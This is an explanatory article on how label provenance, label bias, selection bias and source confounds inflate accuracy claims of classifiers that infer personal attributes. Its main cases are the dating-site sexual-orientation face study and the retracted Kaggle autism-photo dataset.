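# Label bias and dataset provenance in classifiers trained on user-reported personal attributes

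## How a classifier of a personal attribute is built and scored

A classifier is a computer program that sorts examples into categories. Some classifiers use a photograph, a writing sample or data from an online account to guess a person's sexual orientation, politics, personality, health or age. The program derives its rules from a dataset in which every example already has an answer, called a label. For personal attributes, the labels often come from the people themselves, through a survey or an online profile. Researchers then report how often the program reproduces those labels. The value of this figure depends on the dataset's provenance, which includes who produced the data and the labels, where, for what purpose, and what anyone did to them afterwards.

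### From a person to a score

Building a classifier starts with collecting examples, such as one profile photo from each of several thousand people, and attaching a label to each. Researchers then convert each example into numbers, called features. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), an audit of classifiers that separate real from fake news, turns each article into up to 50,000 numbers, one for each common word or two-word phrase. A number is large when its word or phrase occurs often in that article and in few others. Faces take more processing than text. *Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which predicts personality type from photographs, crops each face to 112 by 112 pixels and passes it to neural networks, one of which condenses it to 2,048 numbers.

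The next step is to fit the model to the labels. In the simplest models, each feature has one weight. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels as closely as the method allows. A neural network has far more weights, arranged in layers, but it is also fitted to the labels, and in both cases fitting uses no other record of the attribute.

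A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some examples back and score the model on those. Verma's standard split used 70% of the articles for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. When the examples come from people, all of a person's examples should go on the same side of the split. Chen and colleagues trained on 568,675 images of 3,092 people and tested on 39,788 images of 216 others. To show the effect of this choice, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed a teaching example with 600 snippets of brain recordings from 30 people. Accuracy was 97.0% when snippets from one person could fall on both sides of the split, and 71.0% when each person stayed on one side.

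### Four places a label can come from

A survey self-report is a person's own answer to a researcher's question. In *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2024), participants filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers compared the scores with measurements of their Facebook profile pictures.

A label taken from a user's profile requires more inference, because the user entered the information for some other reason. In their 2018 study of faces and sexual orientation, Wang and Kosinski labelled dating-site photos by the gender each user was seeking.

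Sometimes the label is an outsider's guess. Chen and colleagues took their labels from a website whose visitors vote on other people's personality types. They call their target "apparent" personality, meaning the impression a face makes. The same picture can also have both kinds of label. *For a semiotic AI* (2024) describes earlier work on Facebook profile pictures that used both the users' assessments of themselves and the traits that others attributed to them. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels have different targets, even if both papers use the word "personality".

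An independent record is one that somebody made for another purpose, such as a diagnosis in a medical file or an arrest in a police database. It avoids the bias that comes from people wanting to look good, but it has other errors. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point out that medical data miss illness in people with poor access to care, and that arrests reflect where the police patrol.

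### One small dataset, spoiled in four ways

Suppose a researcher wants a classifier that recognises smokers from their profile photos. In an invented sample of twenty people, ten smoke and ten do not, and five in each group wear glasses in their photo. With correct labels, glasses do not help identify smokers. The rule "no glasses, so smoker" is right about five smokers and five non-smokers, or ten of the twenty people, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

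A clerk might mistype four labels, recording two smokers as non-smokers and two non-smokers as smokers. In each pair, one person wears glasses and one does not. This is **random label error**: given a person's true class, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on their features. Half of each labelled group still wears glasses, so the glasses rule still scores ten out of twenty. Good classifiers score lower, however. A perfect detector of smoking would now score sixteen, because four labels are wrong.

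If every label has the same chance *e* of being flipped, a classifier with true error rate *R* will disagree with the labels at the rate *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*. With *e* at 20%, a perfect classifier appears to have a 20% error rate, and coin-tossing still appears to have 50%. As long as *e* is below one half, the more accurate of two classifiers is still expected to have the lower measured error rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason learning from such labels works, provided there are enough of them.

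Suppose the labels instead come from asking the twenty people themselves. Two smokers with glasses answer "no" to seem sensible, and two non-smokers without glasses answer "yes" to seem daring. Four labels are wrong, as before, but now seven of the ten labelled smokers have bare faces and seven of the ten labelled non-smokers wear glasses. The useless rule scores fourteen out of twenty, because the classifier has picked up a real pattern in who says they smoke. Errors like these are **label bias**, systematic error that depends on who the person is or how they look, write or behave.

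Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced label bias into seven datasets by switching favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of one disadvantaged group, in the training data only. They found this a more serious source of discrimination than removing members of the group from the training data. They could measure the effect because they had left the test labels unchanged. A researcher whose only labels are the users' own answers has no such unaltered test set, so the bias in the training labels is also present in the test labels.

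Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, distinguish label errors that are independent of both the true class and the features, errors whose rate depends only on the true class, and errors that also depend on the features. The first two kinds correspond to random label error and the third to label bias. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the third as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the recorded label ỹ given the features x and the true class y. It is usually hard to establish which kind a given dataset contains. In 2014, Frénay and Kabán knew of only a few real datasets in which anyone had identified the mislabelled examples.

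A dataset can be biased even when every label is correct. Suppose a researcher wants to make a claim about a population of twenty people, but only twelve of them use the site that supplies the data. Among those twelve, five smokers don't wear glasses and one does, while five non-smokers wear glasses and one doesn't. A rule that classifies people without glasses as smokers and people with glasses as non-smokers is right for ten of the twelve, or 83%, but does no better than a coin toss on all twenty. This is **selection bias**, a difference between the people in the dataset and the people the claim is about, caused by how people came to be included.

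The last fault can occur even when everyone is included and the labels are correct. If the researcher gathers the smokers' photos from a site that adds a thin white border and the non-smokers' photos from a site that does not, a rule that classifies anyone with a border as a smoker is right for all twenty people. The border is a **confound**, which is something other than the attribute that differs between the labelled classes and lets a classifier tell them apart. A confound that comes from collecting the classes in different places is called a source confound. If the researcher photographed the same people again with one camera, the photos would have no border, and the rule would classify everyone as a non-smoker.

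| Version of the dataset | People | Wrong labels | Rule | Right by the dataset's labels | Right about all 20 people's true habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 0 | No glasses, so smoker | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Random label error | 20 | 4 | No glasses, so smoker | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Label bias | 20 | 4 | No glasses, so smoker | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection bias | 12 | 0 | No glasses, so smoker | 10 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
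| Source confound | 20 | 0 | Border, so smoker | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20, on new photos |

### Counting pairs, and counting people

Real classifiers seldom apply a one-line rule. They give each person a score, and the most common summary of how good the scores are is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of smokers caught against the share of non-smokers wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. An easier way to get the same number is to compare every smoker with every non-smoker and find the share of pairs in which the smoker has the higher score. If a model scores four smokers and four non-smokers held out from training, the AUC is the number of such pairs divided by 16.

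| | Non-smoker, .7 | Non-smoker, .4 | Non-smoker, .2 | Non-smoker, .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, .9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker, .8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker, .6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker, .3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier ranks the smoker higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about .81. A tie would count as half. In general, the AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of .50, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

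To classify people, somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the model flags them as smokers. At a threshold of .65, the model flags three people, with scores of .9, .8 and .7. **Accuracy** is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly. Here it flags two smokers and does not flag three non-smokers, so it is right about five of eight people, or 62.5%. **Precision** is the share of flagged people who have the attribute, here two of three. **Recall** is the share of people with the attribute whom the model flags, here two of four. Lowering the threshold to .35 raises recall to three of four and reduces precision to three of five. The AUC stays at .81 because the ranking has not changed. An AUC of .81 does not mean that the model classifies 81% of people correctly, and no threshold gets more than six of these eight people right.

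Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper that uses both sets of terms, acknowledges that the AUC "does not tell the full story". Accuracy can also mislead. Baygin and colleagues describe a test set of eighteen cases with only one positive. A model can get seventeen right, but its 94.4% accuracy shows almost nothing about whether it can find positives.

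The **base rate** is the share of a population that has the attribute. The eight people above were chosen to give a base rate of 50%, and researchers often balance their datasets in the same way. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% halves precision, from 94.4% to 47.2%, while the AUC stays at .934.

### What cross-validation can and cannot catch

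When a dataset has few people, the score from a single split into training and test sets depends heavily on who happens to be in the test set. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. With twenty people, for example, the researcher might divide them into five groups of four, called folds, fit the model on sixteen people, score it on the other four, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Each person receives one prediction from a model that wasn't trained on their data, and the researcher pools or averages the results.

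Done properly, cross-validation catches a model that has memorised its training data, but information can leak between the training and test data before any model is fitted. In another constructed example, Baygin and colleagues attached random labels to pure noise, so there was nothing to learn. When they picked the most promising features from the whole dataset before cross-validating, accuracy was 93.3%. Accuracy fell to 51.7% when they repeated the selection within each round, using only the people in the training set.

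Rearranging the folds does not help with a fault that all of them share. If every smoker's photo has a white border, the border marks the smokers among both the sixteen people used for training and the four used for testing. A rule based on the border scores perfectly in all five rounds, and this consistency makes it look more trustworthy. Cross-validation also misses biased labels, because every fold is scored against them, and the absence of the eight people who never joined the site, because they appear in no fold. Baygin and colleagues state that no form of internal validation can repair an unrepresentative group of people or systematic label error.

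Verma's audit, which concerns news articles and not people, shows how much scores on the two kinds of test can differ. The real articles in the corpus all came from one news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After Verma removed the name, the topic tags and the duplicate articles, a small language model trained on part of what remained still reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of .9995 on held-out articles of the same kind. On a separately built collection of political claims, that model and two simpler ones had AUCs between .54 and .57. Some of the drop may come from moving from whole articles to short statements, but the held-out score did not predict it.

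An external test, on people sampled and labelled independently of the training data, could reveal a problem. Testing on a held-out part of the original sample does not qualify. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) makes this point about its own results, and calls for data from a new hospital, a later period or a newly recruited group of patients before those results are treated as confirmed.

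### Predicting a label and detecting an attribute

Diochnos distinguishes risk from disagreement rate, two terms that papers on personal attributes tend to conflate. Risk is the model's true error rate, calculated as the share of wrong predictions when the labels are known to be correct. If the labels may be faulty, the same calculation gives only the disagreement rate, which is how often the model and the labels differ. For user-reported attributes, researchers have normally measured only the disagreement rate.

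Even perfect labels would not explain why the classes differ. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on quantitative reasoning, describes a hypothetical neural network that can identify born-again Christians from their Facebook photos, with successes that involve differences in how brightly the faces are lit. The experiment would establish only that the network can separate the two sets of photos, not that it has detected the light of the Holy Spirit. Different habits of grooming, expression or photography would be enough to explain the separation.

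A good score on held-out people is enough to support the claim that a model predicts the label in its dataset. The much stronger claim that it detects the attribute in people also depends on three conditions that the held-out score does not test: the labels reflect the attribute, the people in the dataset resemble the people the claim is about, and the model does not rely on some other difference between the classes.

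## Tracing where the labels came from

Before a classifier is trained on a label, someone fills in a form, a researcher copies the entry, one rule converts it to a 0 or a 1, and other rules determine whether the example stays in the dataset. A held-out score doesn't show any of these steps, so anyone judging the score has to reconstruct them from the methods section, the supplementary files and whatever data the researchers shared. It helps to ask about the steps in the order they happened.

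1. Who made the original entry? It could be the person in the photo, a parent, a doctor, a stranger or the researcher.
2. Which field did they fill in, and what answers did it allow? A form that offers only "men" or "women" cannot record "both".
3. Who was going to read it? People present themselves differently to a possible partner, an employer and an anonymous survey.
4. What rule turned the entry into a label?
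5. Which examples did somebody remove, and who or what made the decision?
6. How did the researchers balance the classes, for instance by size or by age?
7. Did they split the data by person, so that nobody had photos in both the training set and the test set?

Sometimes nobody outside the research team can tell where the labels came from. That is worth recording, because readers then have to take the accuracy figure on trust.

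### How a dating profile became a label

Wang and Kosinski collected 301,101 images of 75,223 users from public profiles on a US dating site, which they did not name. They based the labels on the partner gender that users had entered in their own profiles. They labeled users looking for partners of their own gender "gay" and those looking for partners of the other gender "heterosexual". Nobody asked the users how they would describe their own sexual orientation, so the labels are derived from profiles rather than self-reported.

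Kosinski and Wang's later account blurs the difference between whom people sought and how they described themselves. In *Author Note*, a set of answers to critics that they last updated in March 2022, they write that they studied white people who "self-reported to be gay or straight", and they mention participants "who told us that they were straight". They also describe the source as "a publicly available database". Someone who read only the note would picture a survey. The difference is harmless for a man who seeks only men and calls himself gay, but it matters for anyone whose search and self-description don't match. Naming the label after the attribute hides those people.

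The answers the field allowed are harder to establish. Kosinski and Wang confirm that they left bisexual people out of the analysis, and accept that some users they categorised as gay or heterosexual may have been bisexual. The size of this problem depends on whether the site let users look for both men and women, and on how many did. Anyone who knew which site it was could check the sign-up form to see whether it offered that option.

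The users were writing for potential partners. Kosinski and Wang argue that people who go to a dating site voluntarily have little incentive to lie about their orientation. This is reasonable for the partner field, since a false entry would bring the wrong matches. But the same audience also influenced which photos users chose. Dan Simpson (2017), in *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that his profile pictures on Facebook and on two gay dating apps all differ because he picks each one for the people who will see it. An honest label can therefore come with a photo chosen to attract the people named in the partner field. Kosinski and Wang call the dating-site sample "a serious limitation", but a test with Facebook pictures and a comparison with human judges led them to believe that the photos were not unusually revealing.

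### Four users in five drop out

Wang and Kosinski filtered out most of the people in their original sample before building the classifier. They used Face++, a commercial program that locates faces in images, to discard images with several faces, a partly hidden or very small face, or a head turned away from the camera. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then inspected the remaining faces. Wang and Kosinski kept a face only if at least four of six workers approved it as adult, white, fully visible and of the gender stated on the profile.

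The software and the workers excluded people for different reasons. The Face++ step favours users who post clear, frontal portraits. The gender check depends on how masculine or feminine a person looks to strangers. Simpson suspects that it removed butch lesbians, femme gay men and people with an androgynous style, and wonders why the authors did not accept each user's stated gender. They did accept the same profile's entry about whom the user was looking for.

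It is not clear that this check made the results look better. Kosinski and Wang report that the faces their model rated most likely to be gay tended to be gender-atypical, so a filter that discards the most atypical faces may well have removed some of the easiest cases. But the check did change who the results are about, and the restriction to white users did so more openly. Kosinski and Wang say that they tried to obtain a more diverse sample and could not. The workers guessed who was white by looking at the pictures.

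Finally, the authors randomly removed users within each gender until the gay and heterosexual groups were equal in size and similar in age. Without the age matching, a classifier could have scored well by detecting signs of age, such as wrinkles. The equal group sizes give the dataset a base rate of 50%, far above the share of gay people in any national population.

After filtering and balancing, 14,776 users and 35,326 images remained, or 20% of the original users and 12% of the original images. The users included 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians, with the same numbers of heterosexual men and women. Separate counts of gay and heterosexual users after each step would show how the filters affected each group. If the crowd workers had rejected 10% of heterosexual women and 25% of lesbians, for example, the final balancing would have hidden the difference by making the groups equal in size.

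### From a face to an AUC

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to tell whether two photos show the same person, rather than training one to recognise sexual orientation. VGG-Face computes 4,096 numbers for each face. Wang and Kosinski reduced these to 500 with singular value decomposition, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most across the faces. They chose a face-recognition network partly because it relies on features that stay constant across photos of the same person. They thought this made the model less likely to pick up superficial differences, although a habitual beard or pair of glasses also stays constant.

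The classifier itself was a logistic regression, which is the simple kind of model with one weight per feature. It computes

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀*x*₅₀₀

where the *x*'s are the 500 numbers for a face, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. It then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). For someone labelled gay the penalty for a poor prediction is −log *p*, and for someone labelled heterosexual it is −log(1 − *p*), so that confident mistakes cost the most. With 500 weights to adjust, a model can start to fit accidents of the training sample. The authors limited this with a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

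(sum of the prediction penalties) + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₅₀₀|).

The method now penalizes every weight. If a feature improves the predictions by less than the penalty on its weight, the method sets that weight to exactly zero. A larger *λ* removes more features.

The authors divided the users into 20 folds for testing and put all of a user's photos in the same fold, so the study does well on question 7.

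| Photos per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| One | .81 | .71 |
| Five | .91 | .83 |

Given one photo each of a gay man and a heterosexual man from the dataset, the model ranked the gay man higher 81% of the time. Scores improve with five photos per person because averaging the predictions reduces the effect of quirks in any single picture, such as an odd shadow. The five-photo scores also cover fewer people. The final sample had 35,326 images of 14,776 users, with at least one image each, so at most 35% of users can have had five. The scores of .91 and .83 therefore describe a minority who had posted at least five clear portraits. Kosinski and Wang open their note with these two figures, as 91% and 83%, and mention the five photos only later.

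### A disputed rerun of the shared data

Wang and Kosinski have posted an anonymised dataset and the analysis code on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, with permission from Stanford's ethics board. They invite users to report problems. An anonymous psychologist reported some to Gelman instead, and he published them in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*.

The first problem was with the sample. In March 2022 the psychologist's collaborators shuffled the order of the shared data five million times and applied the paper's balancing procedure after each shuffle. If the original order had been random, the published number of users should have fallen within the range of the results, but it was lower than every result for both men and women.

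| | Published | Lowest of 5 million shuffles | Highest of 5 million shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 3,947 | 3,994 | 4,110 |
| Lesbians | 3,441 | 3,760 | 3,846 |

In February 2023 the analysts repeated the exercise on a newer version of the shared files. Shuffling no longer changed the counts, but they still did not match the published ones. The analysts then shuffled the newer data once and refitted the regression. The resulting AUCs were all below .57, compared with the published .81 and .71 for single photos.

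Judging by the counts, running the shared code on the shared data does not reproduce the paper's sample. The gap for lesbians is at least 319 people, or 9% of the published group. That is a documentation failure of some kind, but adding 9% to one group would hardly make a working classifier useless. The AUC finding would be much more serious if it held up, and Gelman singled it out as a concern. He also wrote that he had not looked at the raw data or run the code, and he was wary of the analysts' belief that only one explanation was possible.

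The shared data also differ from the data in the paper. In a note at the top of the script, the authors explain that to protect participants they removed some variables, added a small amount of random noise to age and to the face vectors (the lists of numbers that describe each face), and reordered the face vectors. They expected results to be "minimally different", but Gelman thought the differences were larger than that. Noise in the ages could change which users the balancing step removes, and therefore the counts, but a little noise in the face vectors should not lower an AUC from .81 to .57.

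The shuffling itself might explain the low AUC. If a script matches people to faces by their position in two lists, shuffling only one list would attach the labels to the wrong faces and lower the AUC to about .50, however good the original data were. It is not known whether anything like this happened. Running the same script on the same files without shuffling would test it. An AUC near .81 would point to the shuffle as the cause, while one near .57 would point to the files.

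Wang and Kosinski do not appear to have replied in public. Their note does not mention the reanalysis, but it cites two later studies with independently collected photos as successful replications. Those studies are evidence about whether a model can classify photos of this kind, but they cannot explain why the shared files gave different counts. The psychologist's covering letter also contains a discrepancy, as it puts the share of images analysed at about half, while the published totals give 12%. For now, the reanalysis is a good reason for someone to rerun the code, but it is not enough to justify replacing .81 with .57.

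### Children's faces with no diagnosis on record

In the dating-site study, the labels can be traced only as far as the name of the website. For a popular set of children's photos, even question 1 can't be answered, because nobody knows who the children are. *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, an investigation by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, traces the set to Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer. In 2019 he downloaded photos of children from "websites devoted to the subject of autism" and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. The set has more than 2,900 photos, half labelled autistic and half not.

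The label depended, in effect, on the kind of website where the photo had appeared, and no parent or doctor entered a diagnosis. A child pictured on an autism website might be autistic, or might be a brother, a classmate or a model in a stock photo. The labels in the other half of the dataset are also unreliable. In *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, Tim Kersjes, the publisher's head of research integrity, says the comparison photos came from across the internet. Some of those children may be autistic. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody can check either label without knowing who each child is.

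The definition of the label creates a source confound, because "autistic" means "found on an autism website". A model that learns how such websites crop, light or compress their pictures will score well, and researchers cannot use the labels to distinguish it from a model that has learned something about autism.

Researchers had warnings early on. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, report Piosenka's statement that he could not get images of autistic children from institutions or other verifiable sources, and had relied on internet searches that included autism groups on Facebook. Lu and Perkowski used a version of the dataset with 2,936 of the original 3,014 images, after someone had removed the obviously wrong ones. They estimated by eye that about 89% of the children were white.

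Lu and Perkowski trained a model on this set to test the effect of the imbalance. On held-out photos from the same set, it wrongly classified 26 of 141 non-autistic children as autistic, or 18%. On photos of East Asian children from another source, it made the same error on 98 of 113, or 87%. They attribute the higher error rate to the training data, in which they found only 32 East Asian faces. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new photos also came from different places and cameras, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

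The researchers' own alternative dataset fixed one provenance problem but left another. With the families' consent, they obtained photos of children with clinical diagnoses from an autism rehabilitation centre headquartered in Shandong, so the source of the "autistic" label is clear. The non-autistic children came from kindergartens and elementary schools in China. A model trained on these photos reached 95% accuracy, but the two groups again came from different kinds of places, with no overlap.

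Later papers disagree about what the Kaggle set contains. *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism* reports 2,536 images, with about three boys for every girl in the autistic class and roughly equal numbers in the other class. If the classes are the same size, 62.5% of the children are boys. *Robust Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening Based on Facial Images (For Disability Diagnosis)* reports 2,260 boys and 754 girls, which makes the whole set 75% boys.

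A classifier can score above chance by recognizing sex if the ratio of boys to girls differs between the classes. Suppose the classes are the same size, and boys make up three-quarters of the autistic class and half of the other. The rule "boy, so autistic" is then right for 75% of the first class and 50% of the second, for an accuracy of 62.5%. If both classes have three boys to every girl, the same rule is only 50% accurate. *Innovative Strategies for Early Autism Diagnosis* adds that the set has no information on ethnicity, clinical history or the severity of autism. Because the children are anonymous, researchers also cannot rule out that the same child appears in both the training and the test photos.

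### Retractions, and new papers

Springer Nature began retracting papers based on the set on 16 November 2025. Its research integrity team had come across the same photos in two separate investigations within a month, and then searched the publisher's whole output. The team found 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters to retract. The Transmitter counted at least 90 publications that cite some version of the set, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Becker's Behavioral Health reported that by March 2026 Springer Nature had completed most of its retractions and the institute had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles.

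Other publishers followed over the next year. In December 2025, *PLOS One* retracted a paper on diagnosing autism and another on reading autistic children's emotions. In May 2026, Frontiers retracted a paper in *Frontiers in Psychology* and the paper on robot-assisted therapy. In August, Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology withdrew a 2024 comparison of neural networks by Ahmad, Rashid and colleagues. On 20 October, *Brain Sciences* retracted a 2021 paper by Akter, Ali and colleagues, five years after publishing Lu and Perkowski's criticism of the same photos.

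The editors give much the same reasons each time: nobody had documented or verified the diagnoses, and there was no evidence that parents had consented. They do not object to the reported accuracy. Mahmood and Jamel's 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, for example, claimed 91.33% accuracy. The editor did not dispute the calculation, and the model may have matched the labels that often, but the editor no longer accepted that the labels were a reliable indication of autism.

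Most of the authors objected to the retractions. In the case of the *PLOS One* paper on emotions, they replied that they had used Kaggle data in good faith, following what they considered standard practice in their field. At least 90 publications cite the dataset, so they had some basis for this view. A citation to Kaggle shows where a researcher downloaded the data, but readers can easily mistake it for an account of where the labels came from.

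Removing the set at its source did not stop its use. Kaggle took it down in 2022 for violating the site's terms, but Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted what look like copies on Kaggle. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Piosenka and Google. In June 2026, a month after the two Frontiers retractions, another Frontiers journal published Kaur, Singh and colleagues' *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, which reports 96.2% test accuracy on a public set of 2,936 autistic and non-autistic children's faces. This appears to be the same set, based on its name and size. Kaur and colleagues warn that the data lack details of age, gender, ethnicity, camera and lighting, but they do not list diagnosis among the missing information.

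### What a written record could have caught

The standard proposal for documenting datasets is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out questions for a dataset's creators to answer before releasing it. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses are appropriate, and who will maintain it. One question directly relevant to provenance is whether the data were directly observable, reported by the subjects or inferred from other data, and, if reported or inferred, whether anyone verified them.

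For the autism photos, a truthful answer would have been "inferred from the website, not verified". For the dating-site photos, it would have been "inferred from the gender of partner sought", which might have kept "self-reported" out of the later note. The maintenance questions cover how the creators will handle corrections and older versions. Good answers to these would have explained why one description of the autism set lists 3,014 images and another lists 2,936, and what changed in Wang and Kosinski's shared files between 2022 and 2023.

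A datasheet only works if people read it and act on it. Piosenka disclosed in his description of the dataset that the photos came from websites about autism. Lu and Perkowski noticed, but dozens of other teams and their reviewers either did not look or did not think it mattered. Journals could require authors to answer the provenance questions in the paper itself for any dataset they reuse, even if the answer is "unknown".

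Ceccon and colleagues point out that most documentation schemes are qualitative, and they propose a "Data Bias Profile" of numerical measures computed from the data. To measure proxies, for instance, they train a classifier to guess a protected attribute, such as gender, from the other features, and record its AUC. A high AUC means that a model trained on the data can exploit gender even without a gender column. They present the profile as a proof of concept, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, which in their reading requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't specify how.

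This test could not have been run on the autism photos as they were, because the dataset does not record gender or ethnicity. Somebody would first have had to label the children by eye, as Lu and Perkowski did for race. Even with those labels, the test could not have shown that nobody checked the diagnoses, because Ceccon and colleagues designed their measures to need no information from outside the dataset. Such measures can supplement a written history of the labels but cannot replace one.

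### When protecting people prevents checking

Researchers can have good reasons for withholding part of a dataset's history. According to Simpson, Kosinski told *The Economist* that he was withholding the dating site's name to "discourage copycats". Naming the site could also have put its users at risk, because VGG-Face is designed to match photos of the same person, and someone who knew the site could have tried to match its profile pictures to the shared face vectors. The noise and the missing variables in the public files offer some protection against this.

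Because the dating site was not named, outsiders cannot check some of the most important claims. Simpson notes that many gay dating sites cater to narrow groups, so the name would have revealed a good deal about who was in the sample. Without it, he had to guess from the composite faces in the paper. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used photos from three dating sites, which he also did not name, according to The Register (2019), so readers cannot rule out that one of them was the site Wang and Kosinski used.

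Most of this information would not have identified anyone. The authors could have published the exact wording of the partner field and its possible answers, the dates of collection, and the number of gay and heterosexual users left after each filter. They could have given the site's name to the journal's editor in confidence. They permit the shared files to be used only for replicating the original results and ask that nobody use them for new research. This restriction is harder to defend on privacy grounds, and Gelman found it odd, since follow-up work is a large part of the point of sharing data.

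The children in the autism photos had no such protection. Anyone could download their faces labeled with a supposed medical condition, and some journals printed them. Springer Nature therefore decided to remove all but one of the 38 works, leaving only the retraction notices and details such as titles and authors. This keeps the photos from spreading further, but it also means nobody can now read those papers to find out what their authors knew about the labels.

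## Checking what the label measures and how often it is wrong

A label can have a complete history and still record something other than the attribute a paper claims to predict. Anyone checking a label has to establish what it would measure if every entry were accurate before estimating how many entries are wrong, because the first answer determines what counts as an error. For example, researchers use the term "sexual orientation" for several quantities that often don't match.

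### Four quantities called sexual orientation

Surveys measure sexual orientation in three main ways: by identity (the word people use for themselves, such as "gay" or "heterosexual"), attraction (whom they have felt drawn to) and behaviour (whom they have had sex with). *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain* (Geary, Tanton and colleagues, 2018) compared all three in a random sample of 15,162 people aged 16 to 74, interviewed from 2010 to 2012. *Population Percentage and Population Size of Men Who Have Sex With Men* (Bennett, DuBose and colleagues, 2024) pooled men's answers in five national US surveys from 2017 to 2021.

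| | British men | British women | US men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as gay, lesbian or bisexual | 2.5% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Report same-sex attraction | 6.5% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Have ever had same-sex sex | 5.5% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

The attraction figures depend heavily on how much same-sex attraction the researchers require. The British figure includes anyone who has felt attracted to a person of their own sex even once. Bennett and colleagues counted only men who were attracted to men at least as much as to women. When they added men who were "mostly attracted to women", their figure rose from 4.9% to 9.3%.

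The three British groups overlap only partly. Only about 1.7% of men, and a similar share of women, identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual, reported same-sex attraction, and had had same-sex sex in the past five years. Among people who had had same-sex sex in that period, 28% of the men and 45% of the women identified as heterosexual. The interview method may explain some of this mismatch, because participants told an interviewer which letter on a card matched their identity but typed their answers about same-sex sex into a computer.

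Bennett and colleagues, however, found "limited fluidity". In one of their surveys, 0.6% of straight-identifying men in 2018 and 2.6% in 2021 reported sex with a man in the past five years. These figures look far lower than 28%, but they are shares of straight-identifying men, while the 28% is a share of men who had had sex with a man in the past five years. In Britain, that group was 2.6% of men, so 28% of it is about 0.7% of all men.

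A heterosexual identity also predicts attraction better than a gay or lesbian identity does. *Mainly heterosexual, bisexual, or other?* (2024) reports that 94.5% of older adults who identified as heterosexual were attracted only to the opposite sex, while 66.7% of those who identified as gay or lesbian were attracted only to their own sex. Among adolescents who described themselves as "completely" heterosexual or "completely" gay or lesbian, the figures were 93.0% and 75.6%.

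People's answers also change over time. In the UK, one person in 15 reported a different sexual identity after six years, according to Lancaster University's *One in 15 in changed reported sexual identity over a six-year period*. People who had moved into a same-sex relationship were about seven times as likely as others to change their answer to gay or lesbian. Datasets should therefore record the date of each answer, since it may not apply to a photo taken in a different year.

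The partner field on a dating site records a fourth quantity, which is whom a user wants to meet through that site at that time. A bisexual woman who is looking only for men this year can fill it in truthfully, and a researcher will class her as heterosexual. Leuner, who repeated Wang and Kosinski's work with new photos, is careful about this in *A Replication Study*. He calls the field "a proxy" for orientation and defines "gay" as having expressed an interest in someone of the same gender. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), who criticise Wang and Kosinski in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, stress that identity, desire and behaviour are distinct, but they are less careful about the label and describe the dating-site users as people who "self-identified as gay".

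None of these surveys asked people what they would enter in a dating site's partner field, and the dating-site studies had only that field, so nobody knows how closely it matches the other three quantities. The match is hardest to guess for women, who report attraction to both sexes more often than men do.

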